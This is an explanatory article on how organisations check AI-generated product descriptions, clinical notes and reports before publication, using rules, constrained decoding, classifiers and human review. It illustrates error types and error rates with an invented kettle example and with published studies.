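# Checking AI-generated text before publication: rules, automatic checks and human review

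## What goes wrong in generated text, and the steps between draft and publication

Many organisations use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write text that customers, patients or readers will see. Online shops generate product descriptions and advertisements, hospitals generate notes of medical appointments, and publishers generate articles. The model's unedited output is a draft. Most drafts have a source record, the data or document that the draft should follow, such as a row in a product database or the recording of a doctor's conversation with a patient. An organisation can check drafts before readers see them, using anything from a list of banned words to a person who reads every text. Skipping these checks is cheaper and faster, but whether it is safe depends on how often drafts are wrong, in what way, and how a mistake affects someone who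 relies on the text.

### How a model turns a record into a draft

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Software puts the source record into a prompt with instructions such as "Write a short description of this kettle for our website". The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again until the draft is complete.

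The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of existing text, and the prompt shifts them. If the record lists a capacity of 1.7 litres, "1.7" becomes by far the likeliest number after "holds". But a great many kettle descriptions also mention a boiling time, so a sentence about boiling time is likely too, whether or not the record contains one. Nothing in this loop goes back over a finished sentence to compare it with the record. (Newer models can generate a stretch of reasoning first and reread the record there, but the same calculation produces the reasoning.)

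Fluent wording is no sign of accuracy. A model rarely gets grammar wrong because grammar follows patterns found throughout the training text, but the capacity of one kettle may appear nowhere except in the record. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) had six systems turn small sets of facts into sentences and used two other models to score the results. The fluency scores differed more between the two scoring models than among the six systems, so the researchers drew no conclusion from them. The share of outputs with a factual fault ranged from about 2% to 23%, depending on the system and the scorer.

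A model can also replace a supplied fact with one it has memorised. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a test with deliberately false records, in which the model Llama4-Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain. It was told to use only the supplied facts and keep every value exactly, but it wrote 1620, the correct year. The same behaviour could introduce errors into a shop's description of a new kettle if the model used last year's specifications instead of the ones supplied.

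### The kinds of error

Commercial text has to satisfy a long list of requirements. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EcomWriteBench*, a test set from the Chinese retailer JD.com, distinguish 37 of them, from character counts to privacy. Seven kinds of error cover most of the ground, and one bad product description can hold them all. Suppose that a shop sells an invented kettle with this source record:

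> Harrow electric kettle. Capacity: 1.7 litres. Body: brushed steel. Warranty: 2 years, heating element only. Safety note: outside gets hot in use.

The shop's policy bans superlatives and requires the safety note in every description. The model produces this draft:

> The Harrow kettle hold 1.5 litres and boils in under three minutes. It has a brushed-steel body and a two-year warranty. It is the best kettle you can buy. Tea first reached Europe in the seventeenth century.

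| Error type | In the draft | In the source record or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | "boils in under three minutes" | No boiling time |
| Altered detail | "1.5 litres" | 1.7 litres |
| Dropped qualifier | "a two-year warranty" | Two years on the heating element only |
| Omission | No safety note | Outside gets hot in use |
| Poor grammar | "kettle hold" | – |
| Off-topic text | The sentence about tea | – |
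| Off-policy text | "the best kettle you can buy" | Policy bans superlatives |

An unsupported claim is a statement that the source record does not back, though it may still be true. The kettle may boil in under three minutes, but nobody can tell from the record, and the shop has now promised it. The wrong capacity and the unlimited warranty are also unsupported claims, but they need separate names because they call for different checks. A program that compares numbers will catch the wrong capacity, "1.5", but will pass the warranty claim because the record does include a two-year period.

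The grammar mistake is the most visible error in the draft and probably the least harmful. The warranty sentence reads well, but a customer with a broken lid could lose money by believing it.

### From the draft to the reader

eBay uses generated documents to summarise the evidence in disputes between buyers and sellers. *Hierarchical Online Prompt Mutation with Dual-Loop Feedback for Guardrailed Evidence Document Generation* (Agaram Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes the system. Software gathers messages, scanned images and case data into one structured record, then selects a prompt and generates the document. Fixed tests and an automated judge check the result. Human reviewers read the flagged cases and a sample of the others, and the verdicts from both the checks and the reviewers feed back into the prompts for later documents. The usual order elsewhere is similar: generation, rules,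 automatic scoring, human screening, publication and monitoring, though many organisations leave out one or more of these steps.

A prompt may include instructions to avoid certain errors, such as "do not use superlatives". These instructions influence the draft, but an organisation that doesn't also check the output cannot know how often the model followed them.

Rules come first because they take almost no computation to run on every draft. A rule-based filter is a fixed, hand-written test that rejects a draft if it contains, for example, "best" or a number absent from the record. A correction rule replaces the faulty part and lets the draft continue. JD.com has used both kinds on its product descriptions. Rules check words, digits and lengths. A rule that requires the safety note will catch its absence from the kettle draft, but only if someone thought to write that rule. The boiling time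 will get past a rule that looks for stray digits, because the draft spells out "three".

Automatic scoring assesses meaning. The scorer may be a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to separate sound texts from faulty ones, or a model judge, a second language model prompted to score or reject the draft. Either could in principle detect that the warranty sentence overstates the warranty in the record. Both also make errors, and someone has to decide how low a score must be to stop a draft.

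In human screening, a person reads the draft before publication and accepts, edits or rejects it. People notice problems that nobody anticipated, such as a history of tea. But to notice a wrong capacity, the reviewer has to check the draft against the record. Omissions are even harder to notice, because nothing in the draft shows that a sentence is missing.

After publication, an organisation can monitor complaints, returns and corrections, or reread a sample of what it has published. This can find errors that all the earlier checks missed, but only after readers have seen them. Complaints also undercount errors, because customers are unlikely to report small ones, such as a 1.7-litre kettle described as holding 1.5 litres.

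A check that compares the draft with the source record cannot catch errors in the record itself. If the database has the wrong capacity, a faithful draft will repeat it.

### Four rates

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 drafts reach a check and 100 of them contain a disqualifying error, meaning one the organisation has decided not to publish.

| | Faulty drafts | Sound drafts | All drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
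| Before the check | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by the check | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Published | 20 | 855 | 875 |

The catch rate is the share of faulty drafts that the check stops, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false rejection rate is the share of sound drafts that the check stops, 45 of 900, or 5%. The acceptance rate is the share of all drafts that get through, 875 of 1,000, or 87.5%. The residual error rate is the share of published texts that contain a disqualifying error after all checks, 20 of 875, or about 2.3%.

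The acceptance rate is the easiest figure for organisations to report, because they can calculate it without knowing which drafts were sound. For the same reason, it is of little use for judging the check. A check that stopped 125 of 1,000 drafts at random would also have an acceptance rate of 87.5%, and about 10% of the texts it let through would be faulty, the same as with no check.

### How often raw drafts are wrong

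*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and drafts the note for the patient's file. It drafted 7,545 notes, and the physicians rated 356 of the drafts (4.7%) for four kinds of error. An accidental inclusion was something that came up in the visit but that the scribe misattributed or should have left out. An omission was something the physician would have written down. A hallucination was content that nobody had discussed. Bias meant including or leaving out information in a way that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group. The physicians scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm if uncorrected).

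| Error | Notes affected, of 356 | Severity 1–3 | Severity 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations tended to be more serious. More than a fifth of hallucinations scored 4 or 5, compared with about a ninth of omissions. One level 1 error left out the patient's use of a supplement. A level 4 error was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. A level 5 error was an incorrect instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

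About two thirds of the notes (242) raised no concern, and 19 notes (5.3%) contained at least one error at level 4 or 5. Taylor and colleagues call the notes generally high in quality, which seems fair for the typical note. But that doesn't justify filing them unread, because if the same share held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained an error that a physician would consider seriously dangerous.

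That extrapolation is rough. The physicians were volunteers, most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, and they judged each draft from their own knowledge of the visit, without a transcript. The count omits anything that both the scribe and the physician missed. It is also unclear how much the physicians' editing fixed. In the 960 notes with editing data, they changed 9% of the words in the median note and nothing in 143 notes (14.9%), some of which presumably needed no change.

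Other figures for AI scribes look much lower. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, cite hallucination rates of around 1–3%, but note that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the study counted as an error.

The UC Davis scribe dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. The October 2026 study by Priyanka and colleagues gives a more current measurement, on a task with a very clear source. Each record held one to seven facts, and the model only had to put them into sentences. One researcher examined the output of two systems on the same 110 records, and a second ruled on the doubtful cases. In 9 of the 110 outputs (8.2%), Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large model from the chip maker Nvidia, added plausible content that the record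 did not contain. It left out a fact once, and never garbled a name or contradicted the record. T5-large, a much older and smaller model that the researchers had trained for this task, had a faithfulness error in 14 outputs and left out facts in 11.

The gap between 14 and 9 could easily be chance, and with a sample of 110, Nemotron's true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The change in the kind of error is more interesting. T5-large misspelt names and reversed relations, which an attentive reader or a simple program might spot. Nemotron's errors were all plausible-sounding additions. The study's two model judges flagged only one of the twelve such additions that human annotators found across both systems, so error rates based only on model judges may be too low.

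With that caution, automatic audits suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used model judges to check 19,390 replies by AI assistants in simulated business tasks, and the judges labelled 6.3% of them ungrounded. The rate was 1.7% for Claude Opus 5, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 23.9% for the older GPT-5.2, though no human review validated the rates for individual models. The measured rate also depends on the checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audited the answers that Reddit generates from its users' comments, running two automatic checkers over 2,000 claims. One checker labelled 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were labelled unsupported by both.

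The Reddit figures are shares of claims, while the clinical ones are shares of notes, which makes a large difference. If each claim in a text has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a text with ten claims has nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one error.

The rate also depends on the prompts. Agaram Sundar and Morabia found that, with a fixed prompt, 15.3% of 600 cases in eBay's dispute documents were flagged for issues. The full system, which adjusted its prompts in response to human and automated feedback, reduced this to 5.2% on the same cases.

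### Small rates at large volume

None of these measurements showed an error rate of zero in raw drafts, but a good model on an easy task may well come close. Suppose 0.5% of drafts contain a disqualifying error. A shop that publishes a hundred descriptions will probably never see one, but a marketplace that publishes a million will put out about 5,000 faulty texts. Medicine has already reached such volumes. Topaz and colleagues mention one health system where more than 7,000 physicians used AI scribes in over 2.5 million patient encounters within 14 months. At the same error rate, more than 12,500 of those notes would be faulty.

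When errors are this rare, a check helps less than one might expect. The check in the table above catches 80% of faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. On the million descriptions, it would stop 4,000 of the 5,000 faulty drafts and let 1,000 reach customers. It would also stop almost 50,000 sound drafts, about twelve for every error it catches, and someone would have to read, regenerate or discard them.

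## Rules that reject or correct a draft

A rule compares characters without interpreting them. It therefore produces the same result on the same draft every time, and anyone can read the rule to find out why a draft failed. However, because it checks only characters, it can pass a false sentence or reject a true one.

### The main kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a list of banned terms. The kettle shop could list "best" and "finest" and stop every draft that contains either. But a program that searches for the letters "best" will also stop a draft containing "asbestos". *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that answers questions about companies and must refuse to give investment advice. Its keyword rule blocked harmless questions about "share buybacks", apparently because "buybacks" contains "buy", until the team made it match whole words only. Whole-word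 matching can still let similar claims through, since a ban on "best" does not stop "unbeatable".

Length and format limits are the safest rules because a program can check them without interpreting the text. For example, it can check that an advertisement stays within 90 characters or that a required safety note appears word for word.

A rule can allow only the words in a dictionary of permitted terms, instead of banning specific words. For example, a shop lists the terms that can apply to kettles, such as "cordless" and "brushed steel", and rejects a draft that describes a kettle as "waterproof". Someone has to keep the list up to date, or the rule will reject drafts that correctly describe a new feature.

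Value matching requires each number or name in the draft to appear in the source record. *STAGE* (2026), a method for generating structured data from reports, first normalises both texts by removing differences that don't matter, then looks for the whole value in the source table. If that fails, it looks for each word of the value separately, so "Apple Inc" passes if "apple" and "inc" both appear somewhere in the table. This second check avoids rejecting some correct values, but it could also accept a company name whose words come from two different rows.

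Normalising can also cause errors. The test in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) ignores capitals, spaces, full stops, commas and hyphens, so "TechCorp Inc." matches "TechCorp Inc". This is sensible for names, but a shop that applied the same rule to numbers would treat 1.7 litres as 17 litres.

### Extract, compare, then reject or replace

To check a value inside a sentence, a program first has to find it. Programmers usually do this with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a type of text, such as a number followed by "litres". A rule for the kettle's capacity could look like this:

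```
expected = 1.7        (litres, from the source record)
pattern  = a number followed by "ml", "litre" or "litres"

for each match of the pattern in the draft:
    found = the number, converted to litres
    if found equals expected:
        go on to the next match
    if this is a rule-based filter:
        reject the draft
    if this is a correction rule:
        replace the match with "1.7 litres"
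```

The draft in the previous section began "The Harrow kettle hold 1.5 litres and boils in under three minutes." The pattern matches "1.5 litres", but the correct figure is 1.7. A filter rejects the whole draft, including the accurate sentence about brushed steel. A correction rule produces "The Harrow kettle hold 1.7 litres and boils in under three minutes", which still contains the grammar mistake and the invented boiling time.

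Correcting a draft avoids having to reject it, but can hide a sign of other errors. A draft with one wrong value is probably more likely than others to contain a second, and a reviewer who sees only the corrected text won't know to check it more carefully. A log of corrections would solve this. The rule also does nothing if the draft never mentions capacity, so the shop needs a separate rule for that omission.

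### Where matching breaks

Each of these sentences could appear in a description of the same 1.7-litre kettle:

| Problem | Text in the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "holds a litre and a half" | The pattern finds no digits, so the error passes |
| Implied claim | "makes ten mugs of tea in one go" | The claim passes, though ten mugs need about 2.5 litres |
| Units | "holds 3 pints" | True in British pints, but a filter that requires every number to be in the record rejects it |
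| Negation | "the 2-year warranty excludes the heating element" | The number matches, so the reversed claim passes |
| Another product | "bigger than our old 1.5 litre kettle" | A correction rule changes 1.5 to 1.7 and makes a true sentence false |
| Dependent wording | "at 2 litres, it is our largest kettle" | A correction rule fixes the number, but "largest" stays and may be false |

More rules can deal with some of these cases. A programmer can add pints to the pattern, or require the word "holds" just before the number. Negation and implication are harder because people can phrase them in so many ways. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that write up medical statistics, where a report must not turn an increase into a decrease. The researchers wrote a word-based check for this but used it only as a supplement, because it was unreliable on sentences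 with a negation or a comparison.

They also ran a check that flagged any number without a match in the evidence. On summaries of clinical trials, it raised about twice as many flags for one system as for another (0.23 against 0.11). But when the researchers examined the flags, they found no harmful fabrications in the summaries from the system with more flags, and a rate of about 2.5% in the other system's. Many flags came from parsing errors or harmless details, so counting failed matches can rank two systems in the wrong order.

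If the source record omits the boiling time, the shop has to either reject every boiling time, including true ones, or accept them all. If the record is wrong, a correction rule can replace a true statement with a false one. In the earlier test with false records, such a rule would have changed Llama4-Scout's correct date for the battle back to the false one.

### JD.com's first system, 2021

JD.com has described two systems, used in a live online shop, that check drafts against rules before human review. Both predate ChatGPT and used much weaker models than today's, so their error rates are less relevant now than the way they arranged the checks.

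*Automatic Product Copywriting for E-Commerce* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the first system, which JD.com put into service in February 2021. It generated descriptions from a product's title, attributes and advertising slogan. One of its two models could copy words directly from this input, which was meant to reduce inaccuracies, but some still got through. One description of the iPhone 11 mentioned a pop-up camera (a "foldable webcam" in the paper's translation), which the phone doesn't have. The team calls such cases rare but gives no count.

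To catch them, the team collected the words and numbers associated with each product, compiled dictionaries and wrote rules for each product category. The rules acted on combinations of terms, so a rule could block "pop-up camera" without blocking every mention of a camera. A second filter rejected poor grammar. It combined several trained grammar checkers using AdaBoost, which trains classifiers one after another, gives extra weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and takes a weighted vote.

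Reviewers screened the remaining descriptions, and the approved ones went into the shop's database. Uploads peaked at 28,570 descriptions a day, with an average daily acceptance rate of 80%. The paper does not define this rate, but it is probably the share that reviewers approved, since screening was the last step before storage. If so, reviewers rejected one in five descriptions that had already passed the rules and the grammar filter. It is unclear how many of those were false rather than just dull.

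JD.com also monitored the system mainly by its acceptance rate. When the rate fell, staff examined the rejected descriptions and fixed the model. Zhang and colleagues mention no similar check on accepted descriptions, where the harmful errors would be. If a hurried reviewer had approved a false claim about a camera, the acceptance rate would have risen slightly and made the system appear to be working better.

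By September 2021 the system had generated 2.53 million descriptions. In a randomised test on about 500,000 products, the copying model's descriptions raised the share of viewers who clicked by 3.44% and the share of clicks that led to a purchase by 3.40%, compared with an older generator. In a second test, the other model produced further gains of 1.3% and 0.8%. Year on year, clicks rose by 4.22% and purchases per click by 3.61%, and the cumulative value of sales made through the system was 213.42% above its February level. None of these figures measures accuracy, and a description that invents a feature, such as a pop-up camera, might well attract clicks.

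More than 2,000 merchants also used a live version as a writing assistant. They could edit the text before displaying it, so in that version the merchants did the human review.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that generated descriptions "are not fool proof" and that a production system needs rules and people to filter them afterwards. But they expected the system to completely replace JD.com's expert writers in the near future.

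### JD.com's second system, 2022

*Automatic Controllable Product Copywriting for E-Commerce* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) describes the second system, which added correction. It writes about a chosen topic, such as a laptop's battery or screen. JD.com introduced it in October 2021, and by the time of the paper it had delivered 56,000 texts in six product categories.

Early drafts could not be published as they were because some product attributes were wrong and some texts strayed from the chosen topic. To correct the attributes, the team wrote regular expressions to extract the common ones, compared them with JD.com's product data and replaced any that differed. This is the correction rule in the pseudocode above, and it has the same problem with wording that depends on the replaced value.

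The team used a topic filter to catch the second fault. They used a language model to generate words that could stand in for each topic's name, and kept the 50 most frequent. The filter assigned each text to the topic with the most matching words and discarded the text if that was not the requested topic. People then screened the remaining texts, as in the first system.

Reviewers judged 96.29% of the texts about mobile phones "valid", meaning fit and informative enough to display. (In one passage, the paper gives the same figure for men's clothing.) The rate was 99.45% for home appliances, 96.25% for facial skin care, 95.06% for computers and 91.40% for women's clothing. Guo and colleagues attribute the appliance result to standardised product data. That seems plausible, and such data would help a correction rule as well as the generator, because a database can record a fridge's energy rating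 but not whether a dress is flattering.

It is impossible to tell how much the rules contributed, because the researchers did not test their generator with the rules switched off. They compared it with two other generators, whose texts were valid 93.88% and 95.66% of the time, and with a version of their own that lacked special training on shop text (95.80%). They also report that 95.71% of texts matched the requested topic, but the classifier that measured this had also labelled the training data and run the topic filter, so its mistakes would not show up in the figure.

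Neither JD.com paper reports how many errors remained after human screening, how well the rules worked on their own, or how much time reviewers spent. The rise from 80% to 96.29% does not show that the second system was safer, because the two rates come from different products and probably measure different things.

### Rules around newer models

Organisations still use rules with large language models, often alongside a model judge. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes an Amazon advertising system that does this. A rejected draft can now go back to the model for another attempt, which is a change from JD.com's systems.

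Rajpurohit and colleagues' financial prototype shows the procedure in its simplest form. Ordinary code calculates every figure and stores the results in numbered notes. The model Mistral-7B then writes an answer that cites the notes, and a validator checks that every citation exists and that every number in the answer appears in a note. If the answer fails, the program runs the model once more with the same prompt. If the second answer also fails, the program fills in a fixed template from the notes.

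A more informative retry includes the reason for the failure. *ShopGym* (2026), which builds simulated shops for testing AI shopping agents, checks generated tasks against the shop's catalogue. Its rules catch tasks that, for example, name a product that doesn't exist or request a colour option for a product that has none. For most faults, the software sends only the failed tasks back to the model, each with a description of its problem, and then checks the new versions. This should waste fewer drafts than outright rejection. But retries stop once a draft satisfies the rule, even if the draft is false. For example, a model told that "1.5 litres" failed could repeat the figure as "a litre and a half", which the rule might miss.

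Calculated figures need a different approach from copied ones. If sales rose from $6.60 billion to $7.10 billion, an increase of 7.6% is correct even though that number appears nowhere in the data. The financial prototype avoids the problem by calculating the percentage before the model starts writing. *MM-ReportBench* (2026), a test of report writing, instead has three models each write a database query for every numerical claim. It accepts the claim if at least two of the results agree within 1%. This check is less predictable than a fixed rule because the models' queries determine what is calculated, even though code does the arithmetic.

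*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for clinical-trial reports, in which a model interprets inconsistent table labels and fixed code checks the figures. The researchers tested it by planting errors in synthetic data, and they caution that the catch rate applies only to errors their rules cover. The same caution applies to any rule tested on errors its designers thought of.

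Newer systems are still vulnerable to bad source data. On 6 November 2026, Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their full prototype one question about Nvidia and one about Alphabet, Google's parent company. Both answers passed the validator at the first attempt, although they described sample data from the chip maker AMD under the wrong name. The numbers matched the notes, and no rule checked whether the notes were about the company in the question.

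The team then measured the effect on 60 questions about company filings. They changed one figure in each source passage by 18% to 27%, so the model read a plausible but false number. Checking the answers against the altered passage, as the prototype's validator does, caught 35% of the wrong ones, while checking them against the original passage caught 77%. The other 23% passed because their figure matched another number in the original passage. The exact rates depend on the model, which was small, old and right only half the time even with unaltered passages, but the mechanism does not depend on it. A shop could reduce the risk by checking drafts against the manufacturer's data sheet instead of the database row used to generate them.

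### Output in a fixed structure

The rules so far act on finished drafts. A developer can also block some errors during generation by requiring structured output, which divides the text into labelled fields. The usual format is JSON, and a description of the kettle could look like this:

```
{"capacity_litres": 1.5,
 "body": "brushed steel",
 "safety_note": "Outside gets hot in use.",
 "description": "A handsome kettle that boils in under three minutes."}
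```

In constrained decoding, the developer writes a schema, a list of the fields and the type of content each may hold. The software turns this into a grammar that determines which tokens the model may add at each step. After `"capacity_litres":`, for example, it blocks every token that could not be part of a number. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide promises that the required fields will be present and of the right type, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) offers a similar guarantee.

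Constraining a model's output to a schema works well for controlling its form. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a 2024 model with this feature followed complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for an older model. The output can still fail to match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before finishing.

A schema can enforce some of the rules above. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide explains how to restrict a field to a list of permitted values, a range of numbers or a regular expression. The shop could prevent the omission of the safety note by making it a required field with only one permitted wording. A list of permitted body materials would exclude "titanium", but if the list includes glass for other kettles, the model can still describe the steel kettle as glass. JD.com's category dictionaries had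 the same limit. The model can also give the wrong number if the permitted range includes both 1.5 and 1.7.

Required fields can even lead a model to invent values. OpenAI's system requires the model to return a value for every field, and the company warns that a model may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema. If the kettle schema includes a boiling time, the developer should allow an empty value, because otherwise the model has to supply a number even when the record doesn't contain one.

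Tests confirm that output with a valid structure can still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract information from documents into a given schema. GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference answer, and it got every field right in only 46.9% of cases. The best model on values matched 80.4%. The real error rate of a careful setup is presumably lower, because the scoring was strict ("United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American") and the researchers switched off or minimised the models' reasoning. A check for valid structure would still not detect the wrong values that remain.

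*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing a schema changed the share of correct tool calls by 0.0 percentage points in a direct comparison. Tool calls are structured requests to other programs, such as a request to search a database. The Llama and Mistral models tested already produced valid calls without enforcement.

Constraining a model's output to a schema can do harm when the schema is large and deeply nested. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that with such schemas, the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could reduce accuracy and even the share of valid outputs. This is unlikely to matter for a kettle schema with four fields. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, attributes such losses to the whole combination of model, prompt, schema and software, so a team that changes any of these would have to measure the losses again.

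### Letting code write the facts

The kettle's `description` field is the part customers read, but the schema requires only that it contain text, so the boiling time is still in it. A developer could tighten the rules for the other fields until the capacity can only be 1.7, but then ordinary code might as well insert the number, because the model could output only one value.

Fan and colleagues apply this approach to statistical results with a method called claim-locked reporting. Code builds a list of permitted claims from the data. Each claim has fixed numbers, a fixed direction (an increase or a decrease) and a limit on how strong its wording can be. The code then prints the claims, and the model writes only the sentences that connect them.

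Human reviewers compared claim-locked reports of clinical-trial results with reports produced by other methods, reading 120 for each method. Among reports with a clear direction, the model reversed the result in 12.0% when it wrote freely and in 11.2% when it had to follow an output schema. A template did no better, at 14.3%, because the model still chose which values the code inserted. None of the 116 claim-locked reports with a clear direction reversed the result. This is expected, since the code prints a stored direction, but it also shows that the connecting sentences did not contradict it.

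For the kettle, code could print the capacity, the safety note and the exact warranty terms, and the model could write one introductory sentence, which would still need checking for superlatives and invented features. The method also needs reliable fields to print from. A shop's database usually provides these, but for a recording of a doctor's appointment, another model would first have to extract the facts from the transcript. When Singh and colleagues tested extraction from meeting transcripts, the best model got only 23.7% of values exactly right, under scoring that also penalised correct items in the wrong order.

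## Classifiers and language models as checkers

A number-matching rule lets the kettle draft's "two-year warranty" through. To stop it, a check has to take account of the sentence's meaning. An organisation can train a classifier on texts that people have accepted or rejected, score each claim in a draft against the source record, or prompt a language model to judge the draft against written criteria.

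### Training a classifier on past decisions

A shop that screens descriptions by hand collects training data for a classifier, because each text gets a reviewer's verdict. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its wording and, roughly, its meaning. The classifier uses adjustable weights to combine these numbers into a probability that a reviewer would accept the text. During training, the software compares this probability with the reviewer's verdict and changes the weights slightly to bring the two closer, repeating this over thousands of examples. The shop then tests the classifier on texts it kept out of training, picks a threshold, say 0.8, and stops every new draft that scores lower.

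*Design Your Ad* (2026), a study of generated advertising, includes verdicts that such a classifier could learn from. Reviewers rejected an advertisement for a sealant that "permanently" resists discolouration, because the product's list of selling points included resistance to discolouration but not permanence. They rejected another for promising blue light protection, which was not on the product's list. A classifier could learn from the first example that "permanently" is a warning sign. It could learn little from the second by reading advertisements alone, because blue light protection is a true selling point for some products. To catch that error, it would also need the product's list of selling points.

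A classifier also learns the reviewers' mistakes. If they approve wrong capacities because they don't look them up, the classifier will approve them too. And it may miss kinds of error that were rare in its training data. In the comparison described earlier, the older model misspelt names while the newer one added plausible details, so a shop that switches models may need to retrain its classifier.

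When developers have too few rejected texts, they can generate more. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) used GPT-4 to write realistic factual errors and trained small models on the results. Their best model estimates whether a document supports a claim. It was as accurate as GPT-4 at this task, despite having only 770 million parameters (adjustable weights).

### Checking each claim against the record

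A support check applies this kind of model to a whole draft. A program first splits the draft into claims that each state one fact. For each claim, the checker estimates the probability that the record entails it, meaning that if the record is true, the claim must be true as well. The program then combines the probabilities into one score and compares it with a threshold:

```
s_i     = probability that the record entails claim i
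minimum = the lowest of s_1, s_2, ... s_n
mean    = (s_1 + s_2 + ... + s_n) / n

publish if the chosen score is at least the threshold
```

Suppose that rules have already corrected the kettle's capacity, and that the shop has fixed the grammar and removed the superlative and the sentence about tea. The remaining text is "The Harrow kettle holds 1.7 litres and boils in under three minutes. It has a brushed-steel body and a two-year warranty." A support checker might score it like this (the scores are invented):

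| Claim | In the record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle holds 1.7 litres | 1.7 litres | 0.99 |
| It boils in under three minutes | No boiling time | 0.04 |
| It has a brushed-steel body | Brushed steel | 0.98 |
| It has a two-year warranty | Two years, heating element only | 0.62 |

The mean is 0.66 and the minimum is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, a shop will publish the invented boiling time if it uses the mean, but not if it uses the minimum. In longer texts, the mean is even less sensitive to a single low score. If the description had six more claims, each with a score of 0.98, the mean would rise to 0.85, while the minimum would stay at 0.04.

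Scoring a text by its lowest claim score fits the standard that one disqualifying error is enough to reject a text. However, every extra claim adds another chance of a false alarm. If the checker wrongly fails 3% of sound claims, and these errors are independent, it will stop 11% of sound texts with four claims and 46% of sound texts with twenty.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes a compromise, the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. One low score reduces it much more than it reduces the ordinary mean. The method also rejects any text with a claim that the source contradicts. The kettle text would score 0.39 and fail. But the ten-claim version would score 0.68 and pass, because the record doesn't contradict the boiling time and the six extra claims dilute its low score. For a shop that wants to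 stop every invented feature, the minimum is still the safer choice.

People also seem to average over sentences when they judge a whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examines four benchmarks in which each summary has a single human verdict, faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Five language models scored every sentence, and the mean score matched the human verdicts better than the minimum did for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. An annotator also checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries with a "faithful" verdict, and found 61 of them unsupported. A classifier trained on such verdicts will learn to pass an otherwise good text with one false sentence.

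Splitting a draft into claims does not reveal omissions, because a missing safety note produces no claim to score. To find omissions, a shop can treat each required item in the record as a claim and score whether the draft entails it.

### Setting the threshold

If the shop deletes the boiling time, the lowest score in the kettle text becomes 0.62, for the warranty claim. A threshold of 0.5 would let this misleading claim through. A threshold of 0.7 would stop it, but would also stop any accurate paraphrase that scored 0.65. Raising the threshold therefore increases both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, and only a better checker can improve one without worsening the other.

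*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compares checkers that balance the two differently. The commercial fact-checker of the same name combines three models, Readers A, B and C. Hobbs and Hinson tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people have labelled 29,320 claims as supported or unsupported by a given document. The rates below come from a sample of 2,992 claims. The last two columns apply them to an invented batch of 1,000 claims, 50 of which are unsupported.

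| Checker | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Unsupported claims caught, of 50 | Sound claims stopped, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A alone | 67.8% | 10.5% | 34 | 100 |
| GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% | 39 | 166 |
| Reader C alone | 79.5% | 20.3% | 40 | 193 |

Using Reader C instead of Reader A would catch six more errors but stop 93 more sound claims. That may be worthwhile for medical notes but not for text about kettles. The rates are also per claim, so under the minimum rule, only about 40% of texts with four sound claims would get past Reader C if its mistakes are independent. A short, tidy product record should be easier to check than the benchmark's documents, but a shop would have to measure this on its own texts.

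Deciding only the clear cases automatically can reduce the trade-off. When Readers A and B both rated a claim as supported, each with high confidence, their verdict was correct 98.7% of the time, but this agreement settled only a fifth of the claims.

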